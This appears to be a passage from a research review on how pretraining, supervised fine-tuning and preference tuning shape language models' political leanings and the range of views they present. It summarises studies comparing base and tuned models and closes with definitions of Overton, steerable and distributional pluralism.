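Even knowing who the annotators were would not show which stage caused the shift, because the comparison covers everything OpenAI did between davinci and text-davinci-003. Suppose training on example answers moved a model 30 points towards liberals and human feedback then moved it 10 points back. Someone who saw only the first and last versions would find a liberal shift of 20 points, and might blame the annotators whose feedback had reduced it. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers need a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved between them.

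### Opinions from seven countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, had such checkpoints for most of their models. They tested two open base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, four chat models that developers had built from them, and three intermediate versions. They took 245 of the international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected, all of which pollsters had asked in the same seven countries, and calculated how much better each model's answers matched those of Americans than those of people elsewhere.

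The Llama 2 base model agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians, and this gap grew to 4.5 points in the chat model. The gap between Americans and Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat model agreed with them 3.5 points less. The models' agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to their agreement with Americans. The other three chat models followed a similar pattern.

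These results fit the idea that post-training favours American opinion, but they fit poorly with the argument about annotators. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers used to tune three of the four chat models. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human comparisons, but Meta has never released the version from just before that stage, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the example answers.

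All of the base models matched Nigerians better than Americans, which would be strange if their answers reflected opinions absorbed from mostly English web text. They may have spread their answers almost evenly across the options, like the base models in the census experiment, and so matched the most divided population. If so, some of the apparent movement towards the United States could come from the models learning to answer survey questions at all.

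### What the base model already contains

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for every stage of OLMo 3, so researchers can examine each stage more closely. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* analyzes samples of that data. Two language models classified the English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral including all documents unrelated to politics.

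| Training data for OLMo 3 | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main part of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The pretraining samples contain more political text, but the political text in the later stages is more lopsided. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because in tests on human-labelled news articles the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

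The researchers then asked whether OLMo's opinions followed its data. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to the model at each stage, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers to each version. They grouped the statements into eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For the training data, another model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the researchers calculated:

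stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

With 60 documents for a policy and 40 against, the stance would be 0.2.

The base model already had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight issues. Like the later versions, it favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Its positions were weaker than theirs, possibly because base models are bad at following prompts. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the data's stance and the model's was 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference tuning.

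Those correlations are high, but each is based on eight data points, and the confidence interval for the base model runs from about 0.6 to almost 1. They also don't show which stage of training mattered, because on each issue the data lean the same way at every stage. Even the four pretraining collections in the study, which were used to train three different models, correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model that had learned its positions entirely in pretraining would still match the fine-tuning data quite well. These results cover only English text and a single family of models, since the other two models in the study, Falcon 2 and Pythia, have no comparable later stages of training.

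Averaging over thousands of answers may also make a base model's stance seem more consistent than it is. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences to complete. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people. Asked about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the organisation's own voice, and it did the same for the American Civil Liberties Union. A base model seems to have learned many people's positions along with the phrases that usually introduce them. A model that leans slightly left on average can therefore still give a strongly conservative answer to a particular prompt.

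### What example answers teach

If a base model can continue a text from either side of an issue, something must determine which stance it takes as an assistant. To find out when this happens, Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, with three to eight billion parameters, and tested each one repeatedly during training. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from what participants in PRISM had asked. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own in 92 of 100 cases.

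Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's stance quickly, in a direction that depended on the training examples. When Llama 3 3B was fine-tuned on WildChat, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and that probability had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality (+0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples relevant to the test topics were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

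Both versions began from the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. The difference also arose without direct preference tuning. Training on WildChat and Alpaca, which developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, also taught the model a stance on immigration. However, OpenAI's preference-tuned models wrote the answers in both collections, so this experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from OpenAI's annotators.

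A model may acquire a leaning from example answers that have no political content. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained pairs of Llama models to answer survey questions as opposing groups do, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each model then answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, 5,000 exam questions and 5,000 school mathematics problems. The researchers trained smaller models on these answers alone. Small models trained on the Democratic Llama's answers agreed with Democrats more than those trained on the Republican Llama's answers, and the pairs divided by education and religion showed the same pattern. The pattern held for every combination of dataset and small model, including models from the Qwen and OLMo families.

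A company that has one model write mathematics solutions to train another may therefore pass on some of the first model's politics. Ordinary models would probably pass on less, because Liu and colleagues had deliberately given the Llama models in this experiment unusually strong leanings.

Training on examples also strongly affects how well a model understands people. Ryan and colleagues had their models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game between speakers of different kinds of English. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning changed accuracy far less. The game tests understanding rather than opinions, but the results also suggest that a model starts to suit some people better than others during supervised fine-tuning.

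### How much does ordinary preference tuning change?

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the answers in one, UltraFeedback, and Anthropic's crowdworkers compared the answers in the other. The researchers used PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a method similar to DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model). They conclude that preference tuning caused "minimal to no" change in the models' values.

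Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less tidy. The table shows how much the average probability of a supportive answer changed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 0.27 is not minimal. Even the 0.18 rise on immigration is slightly larger than the 0.15 that Llama 3 3B gained from Alpaca, which the researchers present as evidence that supervised fine-tuning strongly shapes a model. DPO's small numbers are also a little misleading, because opposition grew as well, by 0.10 on both immigration and climate. The models became less neutral in all nine combinations.

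This may have happened, even though the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets rarely differ in stance, because tuning discouraged refusals. Most of the neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined were refusals, and a judge who prefers helpful answers will tend to rank a refusal low. A model that learned to refuse less would have to answer questions about climate change, and might give whatever answer its earlier training made likely. Bhatia and colleagues did not count refusals before and after preference tuning, so this remains a guess. Small differences in reward could also have had large effects, which the mathematics of tuning allows.

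Whatever the explanation, human annotators did not produce these particular shifts directly, because the judgements in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4.

The OLMo data for this stage has 4.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but that ratio alone doesn't show a stronger push to the left. DPO trains the model on the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. A pair in which both answers lean left adds to the count of left-leaning text without giving the model much reason to move left. To find the direction of the push, researchers would have to count how often the preferred answer leans further left than the rejected one, and how often it leans further right.

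Some evidence also suggests that a language model does not always adopt the opinions of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind the chat model Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views of them, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 depending on the year of the poll. Starling's own ranking resembled those of the other models built on Mistral, including the base model, rather than the reward model's.

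Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up during tuning. That seems reasonable, since a reward model can only change answers to prompts that the language model receives. But they ranked countries by how predictable each was as the language model's answer, and common country names are easier to predict than rare ones, which could have masked a modest change in preferences.

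### When the preferred answers take a side

Bhatia and colleagues tested what preference tuning can do with clearer data. They had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. They marked the supportive answer as preferred throughout one version of the dataset and as rejected throughout the other. The table shows the results for the version of Llama 3 3B that had learned from WildChat to be mostly neutral.

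| Method | Immigration, rise in support when preferred | Immigration, rise in opposition when preferred | Abortion, rise in support when preferred | Abortion, rise in opposition when preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO moved the model a long way in both directions. (The 0.46 is a rise in opposition to immigration, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives it as a rise in support. Support fell by 0.06.) Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO mostly strengthens a stance that supervised fine-tuning has already established, and only partly reverses that stance when it pushes against it. The immigration result fits that description, but the abortion result doesn't, because DPO made the model oppose abortion almost always.

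The researchers attribute the different results to the training methods themselves, for example to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. But they also set the learning rate, which controls how far a model moves at each step, twenty times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. They took these settings from common practice, so the comparison may be a fair guide to what developers get, but it can't show that PPO is inherently more conservative.

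PPO didn't always preserve the earlier stance, either. In models that started from Alpaca, training on opposing answers raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. However, the appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong, and it is unclear which model these numbers describe. The paper's statement that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the starting model also calls for caution, because the tuning formula and the paper's own description of PPO imply the opposite.

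Liu and colleagues varied the mixture of opinions in the training data. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers: 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided people by education and 104 by religion. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each and built training sets in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters on these sets, using supervised fine-tuning either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question), or both in either order.

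They measured the outcome as:

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1's majority ÷ answers matching either group's majority

In an invented example, a model gives the Democrats' answer to 60 questions, the Republicans' answer to 20 and some other answer to 20. Leaving out the other answers, its agreement with Democrats is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, the model amplified the imbalance by 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

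On reworded versions of training questions, the models amplified the imbalance on average, whichever methods the researchers used. Supervised fine-tuning alone amplified it about as much as sequences ending in DPO, and sequences ending in GRPO amplified it least. So a model can exaggerate a majority without any preference tuning. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models also moved towards the larger group, but less. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and agreement then roughly matched the mixture in the data. This could matter for current chatbots, many of which reason before they reply, but it hasn't been tested on them.

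Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is directly relevant to recruiting more representative annotators. They used supervised fine-tuning to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to bring each back to 0.5. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture worked for every version. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle.

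This follows from the mathematics of preference tuning. If annotators split evenly between two answers, tuning multiplies the model's odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so a model that favoured one answer by nine to one still does. Supervised fine-tuning, in principle, doesn't preserve the model's earlier leaning, because its goal is to reproduce the examples. A balanced group of annotators might therefore leave in place a leaning that came from the example answers. Correcting it would take either better examples or annotators who deliberately favoured the other side.

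### Does later training replace the earlier stance?

A model can stop expressing a view but retain what it learned about that view. Tam looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model with the version Meta tuned to follow instructions. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to study the numbers the tuned model computes while processing text, and had found a direction in those numbers that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Tam measured where each of the 84 sentence openings fell along that direction.

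The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with higher numbers on the Republican side. The tuned model's scores ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39, and the standard deviation was about 70% lower. When given the sentence about abortion, the tuned model called the subject complex and began listing arguments instead of continuing as an advocate would. The tuned model's average score of 0.17 was slightly on the Republican side, but its answers did not lean right. Tam traces most of that offset to the tweets used in the analysis and some of it to a formal, list-like style that was more common in Republican tweets.

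Tam then broke the activity down into smaller patterns and found five that corresponded to recognisable political messages, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. These patterns appeared occasionally in the base model and never in the tuned one. When Tam added the anti-Biden pattern, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". With the progressive pattern, it called them a moral imperative. The tuned model described the programmes neutrally with either pattern added.

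Tam concludes that tuning cuts the connection between partisan knowledge and the text a model writes, without deleting the knowledge. The claim that the knowledge survives is better supported than the claim that the connection is cut. In the earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction sometimes reversed its stance, so the connection can't have been cut completely. The comparison with the base model is also uncertain because, as Tam acknowledges, the direction came from the tuned model and may not mean the same thing in the base model.

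Liu and colleagues used a different method and found a result compatible with Tam's view. They weakened the changes that the last stage of training had made to a model. Models that had learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones second then returned to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Models that had learned Democratic answers in both stages switched to the Republican answer on only 1%. This direction is expected, since undoing part of the last stage should bring a model closer to the stage before, but the result means that two models with the same questionnaire score can differ in how easily their answers switch from one party's to the other's.

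This helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. The OLMo study traces the direction of a model's stance to pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues find that supervised fine-tuning establishes the stance. Pretraining can supply the positions and make some a little more likely, and the example answers used in fine-tuning can then teach the model whether to voice one, list several or decline. However, Llama's neutral answers could have come from either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, because Meta alternated the two over several rounds and Tam compared only the first and last versions.

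### What this can say about commercial models

Across these experiments, a model's stance can change a lot without any new human feedback, and preference data have the most effect when the preferred answers differ politically from the rejected ones. The experiments used small models, mostly with three to eight billion parameters, and public or purpose-built data. Nobody outside the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Grok has compared those models across successive stages of training in this way.

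The closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who had access to the company's base models. They trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's example answers, skipped the later training stages and compared the results with the released models. Both sets of models behaved similarly on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating in programming tasks and difficult ethical choices. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

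None of those tests measured political stance. A model's readiness to refuse a dangerous request may settle early in training while its treatment of immigration changes later, or the reverse. Still, the results are evidence from large commercial models that supervised fine-tuning can produce much of the behavior people usually credit to reinforcement learning, which makes the results from small models more credible.

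The main reason for caution is that commercial preference data may differ considerably from UltraFeedback. A company that wants its chatbot to be even-handed can collect pairs in which a balanced answer beats a partisan one. Anthropic, for instance, rewards Claude in training for discussing different perspectives without taking sides. The two answers in such a pair would differ in stance, as they did in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues where DPO had a large effect. Preference tuning might then strongly affect a commercial model's stance, but the effect would reflect the company's instructions at least as much as the annotators' own politics. To find out, a company would have to run the same political test on its base model, on the model after supervised fine-tuning and on each later version, and publish all the results.

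## Does tuning reduce the range of views a model presents?

Comparisons of base and tuned models show fairly consistently that post-training makes a model more likely to repeat itself from one answer to the next. Finished models from different companies also give similar answers, but most of the evidence comes from everyday requests, and tuning's role is partly inferred. The most direct comparison found that single answers mention more sides after tuning, and no study has shown that they mention fewer. Where researchers could separate the stages, supervised fine-tuning usually reduced variety more than preference tuning did.

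### Three meanings of narrowing

"Narrowing" can mean that one model gives the same answer each time it is asked, that different models give the same answer, or that a single answer mentions fewer sides. In this invented example, two models each answer the immigration question, which has only two sides, five times.

| What the two models write | Pairs of answers from one model that differ | Pairs of answers from different models that differ | Sides in each answer |
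|---|---|---|---|
| Each argues for immigration three times and against it twice | 60% | 48% | 1 |
| One always argues for it, the other always against | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Both always set out the two cases | 0% | 0% | 2 |

The balanced answer in the last row has the lowest possible score for variety and the highest for sides mentioned. Someone who asks once gets the case for both sides, whereas in the first row they would get only one, at random. So if answers become less varied, readers could be seeing either less of a debate or more of it.

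### Asking the same model again

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of base and tuned models, using the international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between a model's answers and the public's, where 0 means the two are identical. The distance from American opinion grew from 0.43 for the base version to 0.56 for the tuned version of Llama 2 7B, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for OpenAI's models. The tuned models also concentrated their answers on fewer options. These results are now mainly of historical interest because base models respond poorly to survey questions.

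Comparing free text avoids that problem. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to controversial conversations. They used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The Think version reasons before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The table gives the change at each post-training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over all the tasks.

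| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Two other models wrote the example answers for Think, which may be why it lost so much variety at the first stage. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when it learned from a broader mix of examples. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of their variety. How much variety each stage removes therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the method.

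Some of the loss of variety in answers is welcome, because a model that gets better at mathematics gives fewer kinds of wrong answer. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. It was 83% on an instruction-following test and 38% on a programming test. The same calculation can't be done for a question about abortion, because people don't agree on which answers are correct.

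The drop was especially steep on PRISM prompts, where Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its answers had become similar in content and phrasing, yet an automated check found many contradictions between them. The researchers can't tell whether the model was taking different positions or just incoherent. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less. Neither result shows how many sides each answer mentioned.

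### How many sides does one answer give?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 short, controversial questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The chat model's answers varied less from one attempt to the next, and most gave both sides, whereas most of the base model's answers took one side.

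The chat model's answers also shared more vocabulary with each other, with an average overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.17 for the base model. But they were about eleven times as long, at 412 words compared with 37, so the overlap scores are not directly comparable. The extra length let the chat model combine points that the base model had made in separate answers.

To check whether tuning had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues looked at 50 other open-ended questions. When a base model's answer included something the chat model left out, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer as unhelpful. These ratings are more trustworthy for spam and irrelevant text, which base models produce a lot of, than for unpopular opinions, because GPT-4 is itself a tuned model and might mark down the same views that tuning removes.

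Part of the change didn't require tuning, since the base model's stance also became more consistent when the researchers put a few example questions and answers in the prompt. Like other comparisons that skip the intermediate versions, this one can't isolate the annotators' influence. Covering "both" sides is also a low standard, since many disputes have more than two.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar move away from taking sides. The study used 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries, translated into English where necessary. Models had to identify the stance in each post, then say whether they supported it, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. Each post came with five differently worded questions. In all three models whose base and instruction-tuned versions were compared, the tuned version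 gave neutral answers more often.

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers have encouraged neutrality, which seems likely, though the figures don't show which stage of training was responsible. Most answers were still non-neutral after tuning. When the researchers counted only answers that supported or opposed a post, the tuned models were at least as consistent as the base models, and Qwen's agreement across wordings rose from 63.0% to 70.3%.

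A model that picks "neutral" from a list might discuss both sides or refuse to answer if it could write freely. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so the rise also doesn't show how much a model's answers would vary between attempts.

### Do different models give the same answer?

Different models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request, so asking a second chatbot may not provide a different view. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, sampling 50 answers per request from each model. On a similarity scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the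 same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These scores make the convergence look stronger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of them exceeding 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

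The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, and 90% of the answers in the reanalysis compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team had human answers that could show whether people would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample online but suspected that language models had written most of it.

One-word answers are easier to compare with people's. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, repeating each question eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time for trees and "hammer" 95% of the time for tools. When asked for any word at all, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

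Parikh also followed three open models through their stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest towards the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little. This is good evidence that post-training makes models more alike, at least when they name trees, but it may not carry over to politics. The test comes closest to a question of values when it asks models to name a virtue, and there the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23% of responses, one of the lowest shares of any category.

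*Artificial Hivemind* does not compare base and tuned models, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining text, tuning or models learning from one another's output. The claim that tuning makes different companies' models converge on contested questions is still an inference. The Swedish results for Grok also show that convergence is incomplete.

### What 15,000 people wanted from a chatbot

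The largest comparison between people's preferences and models' answers concerns values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) and the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, in a language of their country.

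Each request came with four answers, and participants picked the one they preferred. The researchers had prepared three of them, a balanced answer and two that reflected opposite values. The fourth was the standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the requests tested one of two scales that political scientists use to describe how values differ around the world:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** whether someone emphasises religion and tradition, or reason and social change.
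- **Survival or self-expression:** whether someone emphasises economic and physical security, or individual autonomy.

An answer at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and one at the opposite end 0. Each person's position was the average score of the answers they chose, excluding any choice of the Llama answer. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models generate their own answers to the same requests, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one and scored it in the same way. On the prepared answers, whose correct labels the researchers knew, GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time.

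People in every country varied widely around a balanced average. In English, all 21 models almost always scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi.

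Some of the spread among people is probably noise. A participant's position rested on at most about 14 choices, while a model's score averaged its answers to all the relevant requests. This difference would make the models look more uniform even if they weren't. People also chose from answers that the researchers had designed to be varied, while the models wrote theirs without set options. But noise doesn't explain why people's positions centred on the balanced answers while the models' scores lay to one side.

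Zhang and colleagues found that finished models cover a narrower range of values than the public wants from them. They tested no base models, so the study doesn't show whether tuning narrowed the range.

### Preferences that annotators cannot express

A narrow range of answers, whatever its origin, limits what a model can learn from later feedback. When people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If an annotator who wants a faith-based reply is shown four secular answers, they can only choose the best of those, and the reward model learns nothing about that preference.

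Preference tuning starts from the share of annotators who prefer one answer to another. Developers can't measure that share if no model writes one of the answers, however many countries the annotators come from. They usually get the candidate answers by sampling one model several times or several models once each. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

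Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose to 53%. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did by default.

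The researchers then tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. They used the prompts from PRISM to build three sets of preference data. The candidates in the first set came from sampling one model repeatedly, those in the second came from 21 models, and those in the third came from one model using the new method. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always favoured one end of one scale. The researchers trained two Llama models on each set using fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method.

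With ordinary candidate answers, even from 21 models, the trained models reflected the chosen value only about as often as the original models. With negatively correlated candidates, they did so more often than the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so these percentages may overstate what a person would notice. But it graded the results for all three sets of candidates, and the difference between them is large.

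Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, an open collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one standard Llama answer. They then wrote their own prompts to continue the conversation, which lasted two to four rounds in total.

| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
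|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

The dataset records who made each comparison, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether annotators disagreed on a particular prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. One preferred an answer "for its measured advice". A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but the full dataset is not a representative sample.

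### Can a tuned model still argue the other side?

Users can get around a narrow default if the model will take another perspective on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training also damages that ability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts personal freedom first and one that prioritizes the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, and tested them on new questions throughout training.

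Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics the training hadn't covered. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. The models kept the ability to answer from the other side longer in free text, and some could still argue for the opposing option in their own words after they had stopped picking it.

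Refusals explained only a small part of the failures. Most occurred because the models could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the view they had been asked to take. A little extra training on identifying the matching answer raised Llama's success at taking either side from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. The earlier tuning had apparently made the other perspective hard to elicit without removing it.

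The experiment by Dierking and colleagues is the clearest evidence that tuning itself can narrow the range of views a model presents, because they changed only the training. But they made every preferred answer take the same side, and they note that companies combine many objectives. Public preference datasets would have a far weaker effect, since their answers seldom differ in stance. Commercial models can also still argue either side of many American political questions, judging by their scores on Anthropic's matched pairs.

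### Is less variety a fault?

Low variety between answers has several advantages. If two people ask the same chatbot about immigration, it seems fairer to give them the same account than to give one a case for open borders and the other a case against. A consistent answer is also easier to check and correct. Sorensen and colleagues, who generally argue for more pluralism, accept that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. They also warn against false balance, where a model gives a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one.

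Refusing to take sides can also be a sensible default. Dierking and colleagues see a narrow default as a useful fallback when a model knows nothing about the user, provided the user can override it. On this view, tuning should lead a model to repeat a good survey of the arguments, even though the first measure of narrowing counts that repetition as a loss.

A model can sound neutral by staying close to the centre and leaving out positions that many people hold. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between political neutrality and the number of legitimate viewpoints covered. If every popular chatbot leaves out the same positions, asking a second one won't reveal the omission.

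Measuring the omission requires a list of the positions that an answer should include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

coverage = positions on the list that the answer mentions ÷ all positions on the list

Suppose a list for immigration has five positions: admit more people, admit fewer, keep the total but select by skills, give priority to refugees, and let each region decide. An answer that weighs only the first two, however carefully, gets a score of 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. If the list came from two parties that disagree only about the total, the same answer would score 100%. Adding positions that nobody holds can't lower the score, so researchers need to check separately that people actually hold the views in an answer.

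The measured range of views depends on who lists the opinions that answers are checked against. The PluralEval benchmark takes its list from discussions among ordinary people, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). That is probably better than asking a language model for the list, since the model might leave out the same positions as the answers being tested. But a position that is common in one country may never come up in a discussion held in another, so an answer that covers every side of the American debate can still omit a position that a reader in Nigeria or India would consider obvious.

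## Can broader feedback or different training widen the range?

Broader feedback can change which answers a model tends to give, but it doesn't necessarily widen their range. Training that keeps each group's preferences separate brings a model's answers closer to the groups' views, though the gains so far are modest and each group's version may be as one-sided as the original model. People in India, Brazil and Japan have judged models trained for their countries, but researchers have tested a method for making answers more consistent across languages only on a questionnaire, and have compared models tuned to American social groups only with survey data.

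### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model could reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable), describes every reasonable answer to a question. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A steerable model faithfully adopts a requested perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

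Suppose that 50% of people in an invented country want to admit more immigrants, 30% want fewer and 20% want no change.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model writes about immigration | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every answer sets out all three positions | Whether any position that people hold is missing |
| Steerable | Asked for a trade unionist's view, it gives one | Whether trade unionists actually think this |
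| Distributional | Of 100 answers, about 50 argue for more, 30 for fewer and 20 for no change | Whether the shares match the population's |

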